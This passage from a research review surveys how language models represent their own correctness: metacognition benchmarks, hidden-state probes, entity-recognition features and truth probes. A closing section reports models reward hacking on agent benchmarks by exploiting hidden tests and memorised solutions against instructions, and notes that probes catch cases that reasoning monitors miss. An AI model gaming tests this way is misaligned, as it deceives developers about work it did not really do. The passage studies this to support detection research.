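A model's decisions about its answers offer another measure. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 524 questions to 20 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. The questions cover six areas adapted from cognitive psychology: learning, judging one's own knowledge, social reasoning, attention, executive function and deciding when to seek help. In the first five, the model picks an answer, then chooses whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it is right. The main measure is

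withdraw delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

A model that withdraws answers at random, or never withdraws any, scores about zero.

Eight models averaged at least 15 percentage points, led by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 39.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 31.6. GPT-5.4 scored 27.9. Five models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept nearly every answer whether it was right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers even though almost all were correct. The other six models did not consistently fit any of these patterns.

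The correlation between accuracy and withdraw delta was +0.16, which suggests that the two measures are nearly unrelated, although Cacioli describes their rankings as largely inverted. Model size had no consistent effect either. On the questions about judging one's own knowledge, withdraw delta rose with size among the GPT-5.4 models, fell among the Qwen models and stayed flat among the Gemma models.

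Strong models make few errors on these questions, so some scores are based on very little data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a withdraw delta of 93 points on executive function, where it answered 97.7% of 88 questions correctly and so got only about two wrong. Cacioli also asked each question only once. Moving the cut-offs between profiles by five points would reclassify about half the models.

In the help-seeking task, a model decides before answering whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit or decline for quarter credit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli interprets as a failure to act on their ability to spot errors. A simpler explanation is that taking a hint earns at most half credit, so a model should answer directly whenever it has a better than even chance of being right.

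### Hard questions and unexpressed information

A model may score well on any of these measures by recognising hard questions. Kadavath and colleagues checked for this with two 12-billion-weight models trained on different data. On questions that only one model got right, the average P(IK) was 46% to 48% for that model and 41% for the other. The estimates therefore contained a little information specific to each model.

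*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no such advantage. It trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's success on a general-knowledge test. Given only the questions, each model predicted the other's success about as well as its own. Given the answers too, Qwen predicted Llama's success better than Llama did.

Zhang and colleagues also controlled for difficulty by comparing only questions that the same share of the other three models had answered correctly. Their own method, which uses a record of the model's past successes and failures, still had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with about 0.74 for stated confidence. Stated confidence therefore contains information about correctness that this measure of difficulty can't explain. But the measure is coarse because it relies on only three other models, and a reader of the answer might notice the same flaws as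 the model that wrote it.

A test's format can also provide cues about whether an answer is correct. Yoon and colleagues found that non-reasoning models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it was missing and they had to choose the closest one. This raised their AUROC but didn't require any representation of their own reliability.

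A poor score can also be misleading, because a model may have information that it does not express. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly answered a question about a type of brown, fibrous coal, but claimed not to know when it was asked first whether it knew the answer. Similarly, a model that keeps every answer in Cacioli's test may still be less sure of some than of others, but the test detects doubt only if it is strong enough to make the model withdraw an answer.

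Hidden states could contain some of this unexpressed information. Ghosh and colleagues compared the resolution of several measures. A probe on the prompt's last token scored 0.052, higher than stated confidence (0.032) but lower than agreement among ten samples (0.064).

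## Probes that predict success before the answer is written

To test whether a model represents its chance of success before it answers, researchers give it many questions and save the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. They then grade the model's answers and train a probe to predict the grades from the saved states.

The last token of the prompt can draw on the whole prompt, so *LLM Router* (2026) treats its hidden state as an upper limit on what any single position in the prompt can reveal. The paper uses these states to predict which of several models will answer a query correctly. Researchers often compress such states before training a probe, to make memorisation harder. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, reduces each state from 2,048 numbers to 16.

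The probe reads a state saved before the model starts writing, so it gives every answer to the same question the same score. If the model samples ten answers and six are right, the probe can at best estimate the chance of success, here about 60%, but it cannot identify the four wrong answers.

### One direction for many kinds of fact

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of forecast on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: two Llama models, two Mistral models, Qwen2.5-7B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1. Each model used greedy decoding to answer about 60,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset.

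Their probe is simpler than the logistic kind. They average the hidden states for questions the model got right, average those for questions it got wrong, and take the difference between the two averages as the "correctness direction" w. A new hidden state h then gets the score

score = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

where m is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. The direction would be (2, 0) and the midpoint (2, 1), so a state of (2.5, 4) would score 0.5, on the side of the right answers. The second number would not matter, because it does not differ between the averages.

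The researchers learned the direction from TriviaQA alone and applied it to other datasets. They compared it with each model's stated confidence that it would answer correctly, and with a classifier that predicted each model's success from the text of the question, as encoded by a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

| Test questions | Correctness direction | Classifier on question text | Stated confidence |
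|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 | 0.502–0.643 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 | 0.499–0.637 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 | 0.500–0.758 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 | 0.500–0.665 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 | 0.499–0.913 |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 | 0.503–0.598 |

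On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the direction for five of the six models. A good score on familiar kinds of question is therefore weak evidence of self-assessment, since a classifier can get one by learning which topics are hard. On new kinds of question, covering birth years, cities, medals and simple arithmetic, the direction beat both the text classifier and the model's stated confidence in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the other two, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence did better on arithmetic, reaching 0.913, and the text classifier did better for Qwen on medals. This is good evidence that the direction captures more than the topics in TriviaQA, although another model's hidden states might transfer just as well.

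Probes on early layers predicted success poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle of the network. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 44 of 64 in the DeepSeek-trained model, but 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. A direction trained on only 160 questions worked fairly well, and 2,560 questions were enough to match the result from all 48,540.

The variety of questions in TriviaQA seems to have mattered. Directions learned from narrower datasets were mostly at right angles to each other and did not always transfer, which suggests that some captured clues specific to one kind of question. Directions from Llama 3.3 70B transferred well between the most dataset pairs, but it was the only model of its size in the study, so this is weak evidence that larger models have a more consistent signal.

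### "I don't know" and near misses

Some of the models occasionally replied "I don't know", even though the prompt pressed them to answer in a fixed format. These questions scored very low on the correctness direction, lower than questions the models answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer in training, which helps explain the low scores but not why they were lower than those for other wrong answers. The researchers suggest that the direction also measures confidence, and that a model gives this reply only when its confidence is very low. They did not alter the hidden states, so the result does not show whether the models use this direction when they decline to answer.

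The most extreme scores on birth years fit the same interpretation. Among Mistral 7B's correct answers, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores. A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, also scored very high, but the model gave his birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. The score seems to rise with how much information the model has about a person, which doesn't guarantee a correct birth year.

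### Why the trivia direction fails on word problems

The trivia direction barely predicted success on GSM8K, and using more trivia questions to find it did not help. Choosing the best layer for GSM8K in each model raised the AUROC only to between 0.548 and 0.678, and these figures overstate performance because the choice used the test results.

Hidden states do contain some information about success in mathematics, even though the direction learned from trivia does not transfer to it. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned a direction from GSM8K itself, it predicted success with 65% to 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for the trivia direction. (These figures appear to give right and wrong answers equal weight, so 50% is chance.) *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) likewise describes linear probes that, when trained for the purpose, predict success rates on several mathematics and coding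 benchmarks, including GSM8K. The difficulty those probes detect differs from human difficulty ratings and depends on how the model generates its answers.

A model may therefore have separate forecasts of its success for different kinds of task instead of one general forecast. Simple sums such as 5 plus 2 behaved like factual questions, perhaps because a model can recall their answers as it does a birth year. The GSM8K result is a poor test of the prediction that success is harder to forecast when a model reasons at length. The six models solved only 11% to 44% of the problems, which suggests that they mostly answered without writing out their working.

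### Plans that are wrong from the start

Researchers cannot usually tell what a commercial or open model learned about mathematics from its training text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems. Most experiments used a 12-layer model similar to GPT-2, with roughly 100 million weights. Each problem described how quantities, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom, depended on one another, and asked for the value of one quantity. All arithmetic used remainders after division by 23, which kept the numbers small. The models solved 99% of new problems of the kind they had trained on.

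Many problems included quantities that the solution did not need. Suppose X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the question asks for Y. A solver has to compute X but can ignore E. The training solutions never included unneeded steps, and the models almost never wrote any, so the models must have worked out which quantities mattered before computing them.

To find out when this happened, Ye and colleagues stopped the model at the end of the question, added the name of one quantity, and trained a linear classifier to predict from the resulting hidden state whether the solution needed that quantity. They also slightly adjusted the model's input vectors, because the added name made the text unlike anything in training. The classifier's accuracy ranged from about 95% to 99.9%, depending on the difficulty and format of the problems. The same procedure worked much worse on an untrained network,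 so the information came mainly from what the model had learned.

The researchers then made the models err more often by replacing the question at the end of each problem with a new one. The models sometimes computed quantities they did not need, even in solutions that reached the right answer. The classifier was still right about 90% to 98% of the time overall, but only about 17% to 49% of the time for these quantities. So the hidden state usually encoded these quantities as needed before the model wrote its first step.

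These solutions were inefficient but still reached the right answer. Ye and colleagues found that wrong solutions typically first failed when the model tried to compute a quantity before it had the values it needed. They trained a classifier on the hidden state at the start of the solution and after each sentence to predict whether a quantity was both needed and ready to compute. It was right for only 40% to 61% of the quantities at which the solutions first failed, compared with at least 97% of quantities in general. Many of these readings came partway through a solution, so not all of them are forecasts made before the model began writing.

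The experiment explains some errors more fully than a success probe can, because it identifies the faulty part of the plan. But a hidden state can contain a mistaken plan without containing information that the plan is mistaken. The researchers could recognise the mistake because they had generated the problem and knew which quantities mattered. A success probe might predict errors whether the model estimates its own reliability or simply enters a state that tends to lead to failure.

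### Programs and the length of the prompt

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* provides a similar test on realistic tasks, using a probe that predicts whether a program will pass its unit tests. Carlo Di Cicco, an independent researcher, gave 444 problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and the model's first program passed on 40% of them. The probe's AUROC is 0.881 in the latest version of the study, from June 2026, and was higher in an earlier version.

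Di Cicco got this figure by splitting the tasks at random 50 times, training on 80% and testing on the rest. For each split, Di Cicco used only the training tasks to choose a layer from layers 29 to 36 of the model's 36. The choice was most often layer 30, but the differences between layers were tiny.

Prompt length alone predicts success with an AUROC of 0.657, and three nonlinear classifiers did no better with the same information. Longer prompts may describe harder tasks, and a hidden state can easily reflect prompt length, so the probe could be partly measuring length.

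To remove the effect of length, Di Cicco used a method called residualization. A hidden state in this model has 2,560 numbers. For each one, he fitted a straight line to the training tasks that predicts the number from the prompt's length, and subtracted the prediction:

residual = h − (a + b × length)

Here h is one number in the hidden state, and a and b are the intercept and slope of its line. If a is 1 and b is 0.002, the line predicts a value of 2 for a prompt of 500 tokens. If the actual value is 2.3, the residual is 0.3. Di Cicco also used the lines from the training tasks to compute residuals for the test tasks, then trained and tested a new probe on the residuals. The new probe had an AUROC of 0.842.

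Removing length therefore lowered the probe's score by only 0.039, even though length alone scored 0.157 above chance. The two figures differ because most of the information length provides about a task is also available elsewhere in the hidden state. If long prompts describe harder problems, subtracting the effect of length also discards some real information about difficulty.

The probe may still rely on other shortcuts. Residualization removes only linear effects of length, and the benchmark mixes easy, medium and hard tasks, which another model might also be able to distinguish. The study limited each program to 1,024 tokens, so the probe may have performed better partly by detecting tasks that require long programs. The study also tested only one small model.

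The same experiment suggests that predicting failure does little to help a model find a right answer. When a program failed, the model received its code and the error message and tried again, up to four times. Only 20 of the 266 failed tasks ever passed. Di Cicco had hoped to find a pattern in the hidden states that marked successful repairs, but there were too few of them to analyze.

### Features for familiar names

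For factual questions, a probe's forecast could depend on something as simple as whether the model recognises the name in the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found sparse-autoencoder features that track this recognition in two Gemma 2 models, and similar ones in Llama 3.1 8B.

They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they examined the features active at the last token of each name and calculated

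separation = share of known names that activate the feature − share of unknown names that do

A feature counts as one for unknown names if this difference is strongly negative. To find general features, the researchers ranked features by their weakest result across the four kinds of name. The best ones were in the middle layers, like the correctness direction. In the smaller Gemma model, the top feature for known names was active on "Yellow Submarine", and the top feature for unknown names was active on "Turquoise Submarine", an invented Beatles song.

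Ferrando and colleagues then changed these features in the chat version of the model. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the smaller model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. The same change could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Refusals fell sharply when they altered the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-name direction. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent facts about a nonexistent basketball player, Wilson Brown. These interventions were strong, with added vectors about twice as long as the hidden state. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

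The features also affected how the model retrieved facts. In the Gemma models, early layers gather information about a name at its last token, and attention in later layers carries facts from that token to the end of the prompt. The later layers attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for well-known names. So the feature helps determine whether the model recalls a fact, as well as whether it responds that it doesn't know.

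The autoencoders learned these features from the base model, before any training to refuse. Post-training therefore seems to have repurposed an existing signal, which supports the idea that pretraining alone can produce some representation of what a model knows.

A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. Ferrando and colleagues separately looked for features at the end of the prompt that predicted errors when the model did try to answer. The best one in an older Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.732. It was also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a news report that someone's condition "was not disclosed". This suggests that the model represents its own ignorance with some of the same features it uses to represent other people's.

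### Claude's default refusal

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to reply that it has too little information are active by default when a user asks a question. If the question is about someone famous, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress the refusal and the model answers. The made-up name "Michael Batkin" does not trigger this suppression, so the model declines to name his sport.

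This default probably comes from post-training, because pretraining always requires a guess at the next word. Without the user-assistant conversation format, the same model continued a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball".

Claude consistently replied that Batkin plays chess when the researchers activated the known-answer features, or when they suppressed the features for unknown names or for being unable to answer. When the question was about Jordan, suppressing the known-answer features sometimes made Claude produce words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball". But activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make it refuse that question, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The circuit is therefore only part of the explanation. Anthropic estimates that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation,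 even for short prompts.

The circuit can also fail without any intervention. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several features for known entities and answers were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Claude had recognised Karpathy's name, and this turned off the refusal even though the model had not yet retrieved a paper he wrote.

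## Probes that judge an answer during and after writing

Once a model starts writing, its hidden states depend on its answer as well as the prompt. A probe that reads these states could therefore separate good and bad answers to the same question, unlike a probe that reads only the prompt's states.

### True and false statements

Early studies mostly tested sentences supplied by researchers. For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a detail from elsewhere in a table, such as giving hydrogen an atomic number of 34. They trained a small neural network to classify the sentences from a language model's hidden states, and always tested it on a topic it had not trained on. Using the best of five layers, the classifier was right 71% of the time for OPT-6.7B,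 an early open model from Meta, and 83% for Llama 2 7B. OPT itself, prompted with a few labelled examples, classified only about 54% of sentences correctly.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without using any labels. They wrote two versions of each yes-or-no question, one answered "yes" and one answered "no", and trained a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true. If these probabilities are p⁺ and p⁻, the training loss is

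[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second stops the probe from assigning every version a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. Before training, the researchers subtracted the average "yes" state from every "yes" version and the average "no" state from every "no" version, so that the probe could not simply detect the last word.

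The method averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy stayed above 82%. However, any feature that takes opposite values in the two versions can satisfy the loss, so *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) cautions that the method may find a feature other than the model's knowledge.

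### Why a model's own errors are harder to detect

Falsehoods supplied to a model can be absurd, such as the statement in Azaria and Mitchell's dataset that zebras fly. A model would be very unlikely to write that, so a probe could reject it just by detecting that it is implausible. A model's own errors are usually plausible, at least to that model, and often concern facts it never learned well.

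Azaria and Mitchell also explain how a model can write a sentence and then represent it as false. The model cannot take back tokens it has already written. For example, "Pluto is the smallest" is a natural start because Pluto used to count as the smallest planet, but few true sentences begin that way. GPT-4 continued by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet, which is wrong.

To test whether their classifier could detect a model's own errors, the researchers applied it to 245 sentences that OPT had written. It was right 56% to 64% of the time, depending on the layer, and its AUROC was at most 0.76. With a higher threshold for calling a sentence true, its accuracy reached at most 71%.

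A stricter test gave weaker results. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced the original findings, then had the same two models answer trivia questions ten times each. They kept only the questions that a model got right about half the time, so that classifiers could not succeed by recognising hard questions. Classifiers trained on these answers were right 56% to 59% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. However, both models were old by then, and the classifiers read only the last token, which may be a poor choice.

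### Reading the tokens that contain the answer

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) probed the "exact answer" tokens instead of the last token. These are the tokens that, if altered, would change whether the answer is correct. The team used a language model to find them. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", they are the tokens that make up "Hartford". By the last token, the model is describing the city, and its hidden state may contain little information about whether Hartford was the right answer.

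The researchers tested base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets and let the models answer in their own words. The table gives AUROCs for the chat versions on trivia, pronoun resolution, and mathematics.

| Measure | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, pronouns | Mistral, maths | Llama, trivia | Llama, pronouns | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit among the answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
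| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token written | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The exact-answer probe did best in every column, though on trivia it barely beat the last-token probe for Llama. It beat the end-of-question probe by 0.06 to 0.09 on trivia and by 0.20 to 0.23 on mathematics, which shows how much the answer adds to the forecast. This fits the prediction that success is harder to forecast when the model has to work out the answer. In Mistral, the signal was strong right after the prompt, weakened as the model wrote, and peaked at the answer.

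These probes transferred poorly to other datasets. Most beat chance there, but they rarely beat the lowest logit, which requires no training. The exceptions were mostly between datasets that require similar skills, such as two tests of factual recall or two of common sense. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' direction, which worked on many kinds of fact but failed on word problems, fits this pattern. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness instead of a universal one. They suggest that training probes on more varied data might improve transfer.

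### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of those answers. In the "consistently incorrect" group, the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. In the "many answers" group, it gave more than ten different answers. In the "two competing" group, it gave a right and a wrong answer about equally often.

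They then trained probes to identify each group from the hidden state of the model's greedy answer. Across the four models, the probes identified the "many answers" group well (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90) but did much worse on the "consistently incorrect" group (0.59 to 0.67) and the "two competing" group (0.61 to 0.68). The low scores for consistent errors fit the prediction that probes do badly on self-consistent errors, although these probes were identifying patterns of behaviour, not correctness.

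In a further test, the exact-answer probe chose one of the 30 answers to each question. For Mistral, this raised overall accuracy on trivia, pronouns and mathematics. A probe that only detected hard questions would have given all 30 answers the same score, so the hidden states must also contain information about individual answers.

For some types of error, the probe improved accuracy by 30 to 40 points. One such type was questions that the model usually answered with the same wrong answer but occasionally got right. Accuracy on these questions started very low because the model's most common answer was wrong by definition. The probe brought little improvement on questions that the model usually got right.

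### Hidden factual knowledge

If a probe can pick out right answers that the model rarely gives, the model may contain more knowledge than it expresses. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, developed a way to measure this. They pair every right answer to a question with every wrong one and calculate

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

K resembles AUROC, but it compares only answers to the same question, so a score that reflects only the question's difficulty can't distinguish between them. The researchers calculated K for three external scores: the probability that the model would write the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The internal score came from a linear probe applied to the model's hidden state after the question and answer. They count a model as having hidden knowledge if the internal score has a clearly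 higher average K than every external score.

For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
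| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma would usually answer "BMW", but the probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones. Its scores were poor as probabilities, since it gave "Volvo", a correct answer, only an 8% chance of being right. This doesn't affect K, which depends only on the order of the scores.

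The full study covered Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. It used about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, product makers, musicians' record labels and book authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it had not appeared. The probe had a higher K than any external score for all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external score (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50). The relative gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models were better at checking answers than at producing them.

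The probe had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers trained it on labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions, while the external scores had no such training. Some of the gap may therefore come from the probe learning how to use the model's information, and a model trained to judge answers might close part of it.

For about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2% under greedy decoding to 23.7%, although the samples contained a correct answer for 44.3% of questions. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates whenever it was missing.

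### Intermediate answers in long reasoning

A reasoning model often reaches an answer, doubts it and tries another method, so researchers can test the signal at each attempt before the model has finished. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, divided the reasoning into chunks, starting a new one at phrases such as "wait", "double-check" and "alternatively". Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash found the answer in each chunk and compared it with the answer key. If a chunk had no answer, the researchers merged it with the nearest one that did. They then trained a probe on the final-layer hidden state at the end of each chunk. The probe could be a small nonlinear network, but a linear one also worked for most combinations of model and dataset.

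The study used six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on grade-school word problems, 0.84 on harder problems from the MATH dataset, 0.80 on the AIME mathematics competition and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The highest AUROC on AIME was above 0.9, for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but that test had only 104 intermediate answers to 25 problems. The probes were mostly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.01 to 0.14 across all the models and datasets.

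Probes transferred well between the word problems and MATH. A probe trained on word problems scored 0.56 on logic puzzles, close to chance. A probe trained on logic puzzles scored 0.74 to 0.81 on mathematics, but its probabilities were badly calibrated.

Zhang and colleagues also probed the Llama model partway through each chunk. The probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through, 69% at the halfway point and 79% at its peak. These accuracies are hard to interpret because about 77% of the model's intermediate answers on MATH were correct, so calling every answer correct would have scored nearly as well as the best probe. The researchers had weighted the training to offset this imbalance, so AUROC is a better guide to what the probe detected. A chunk may also recheck an answer the model has already written, so an early reading can reflect the quality of the previous attempt as well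 as predict that of the next one.

The signal was much weaker in an ordinary Llama model that was not trained in long reasoning. The researchers suggest that such training strengthens self-assessment. But the ordinary model gave only one answer per problem, so its probe had at most 1,000 training examples, compared with 6,259 for the reasoning model. The smaller amount of data may explain part of the difference.

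### Stopping when the answer looks right

Researchers can use a calibrated probe to decide when a model should stop reasoning. Zhang and colleagues had the Llama reasoning model solve MATH problems and accepted the first intermediate answer whose probe score exceeded a chosen threshold.

With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy stayed at 88.6% and the model needed 19% fewer tokens. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 saved 24% of tokens and reduced accuracy to 88.2%. At a threshold of 0.8, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% when the model always stopped after a fixed number of intermediate answers and used a similar number of tokens, so stopping sooner does not by itself explain the savings.

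Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models contain information about correctness but do not use it efficiently. The experiment shows that someone with access to the hidden states could save computation, but it is weaker evidence about how the model itself uses the signal. This model learned to reason by imitating text from DeepSeek R1, so it may have learned to repeat R1's lengthy checks regardless of what its hidden states indicate about the answer.

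### Reading the whole response

All the probes so far read one token at a time, but signs of an error may be spread over thousands of tokens. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) introduces Gnosis, which reads the whole response. It takes the final-layer hidden states of all tokens in the prompt and response, and the attention maps, which record how strongly each token drew on every other token at each layer.

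Long responses produce very large attention maps, so Gnosis first compresses its input to a fixed size, for example 192 positions for the hidden states and a 256-by-256 grid for each attention map. One small network summarises the hidden states and another summarises the attention maps. A third combines the two summaries into a probability that the answer is correct. The three networks have about 5 million parameters in total, and the language model does not change.

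Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a separate version of their probe for each language model, using that model's automatically graded answers to about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions. For the largest model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, training took about 12 hours on two graphics processors and cost $25.

The researchers compared Gnosis with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and with Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to score responses. The table shows AUROCs on trivia questions that were not in Gnosis's training data.

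| Model that answered | Average token probability | Skywork (Qwen3 version) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

On competition mathematics, Gnosis scored 0.93 to 0.96 for the three Qwen models and 0.85 for gpt-oss-20b, where Gemini scored 0.92. Gnosis's advantage was smaller on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge that was not part of its training. It scored 0.80 for Qwen3 1.7B, compared with Gemini's 0.76, and 0.75 for gpt-oss-20b, compared with Gemini's 0.78. Some of Gnosis's lead on trivia and mathematics therefore probably comes from training on similar questions, which Gemini did not receive for this task.

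Gnosis also beat a probe that, like Zhang and colleagues', read only the final answer token. For Qwen3 1.7B, Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.95 on mathematics and 0.87 on trivia, compared with 0.86 and 0.71 for the probe. Ghasemabadi and Niu see this as evidence that information about correctness is spread across the response. Attention maps helped most with long reasoning and added little on trivia, where the hidden states contained most of the signal.

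But Gnosis, with 5 million parameters, is also a much more powerful classifier than a linear probe. It can do much of the assessment itself, and it may learn to detect the same flaws a separate reader would find in the text.

A version of Gnosis trained on Qwen3 1.7B could also judge answers from larger Qwen models, so one small judge can be used for a family of models. On mathematics, it scored 0.93 for Qwen3 4B Thinking, compared with 0.96 for the version trained on that model. This transfer suggests that much of what Gnosis detects is not specific to the model that wrote the answer. Transfer worked less well between models with different styles, such as those that write out long reasoning and those that don't.

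Gnosis could assess unfinished responses, although it was trained only on complete ones. On mathematics, when given 40% of a response, it did as well as Skywork or the single-token probe with the whole response. It took about 25 milliseconds per response, compared with 930 milliseconds for Skywork when responses could be up to 12,000 tokens long. A system could therefore stop a failing attempt early or pass the question to a stronger model.

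### A signal that accompanies reward hacking

An answer key cannot capture every kind of quality. A program can pass all its tests because the model wrote a good solution, or because the model found the expected outputs and copied them. Copying them is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers intended. A probe for correctness could miss this, since the grader marks the work as correct.

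Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, tested three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. For example, the models reasoned about hidden tests and reproduced memorised solutions despite instructions to solve the problem independently.

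The signal is a direction in the hidden states, which Goodfire found by subtracting one average state from another, using simple artificial examples of code. To learn what the direction represents, they searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One explained that manufacturers might design computers to do well on a speed test instead of being fast in general use. Another described a system that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, but cheated by hiding information in the maps.

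These passages suggest that the direction represents the general idea of gaming a measure rather than a quirk of the code examples. They also show that the direction responds to descriptions of cheating by others, so its activity during a task does not by itself establish that the model has judged its own conduct, despite the title's claim that models "know".

Goodfire reports that probes for the signal work well beyond their training data and catch cases missed by monitors that read the model's written reasoning. This could matter more as models get better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Probes are less useful when the cheating is obvious. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* found that simple checks of the output worked as well as nearly perfect probes in an experiment with a small Qwen model and a deliberately faulty grader.

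*Breaking Bad* (2026) looks for a signal that appears before the model starts cheating. It studies a "going badly" state, which the researchers identified without using examples of reward hacking. Such a state would be closer to self-assessment than a direction for cheating would be, because it concerns how well the model's work is progressing.

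## Does a probe read the model, or only the question and the text?

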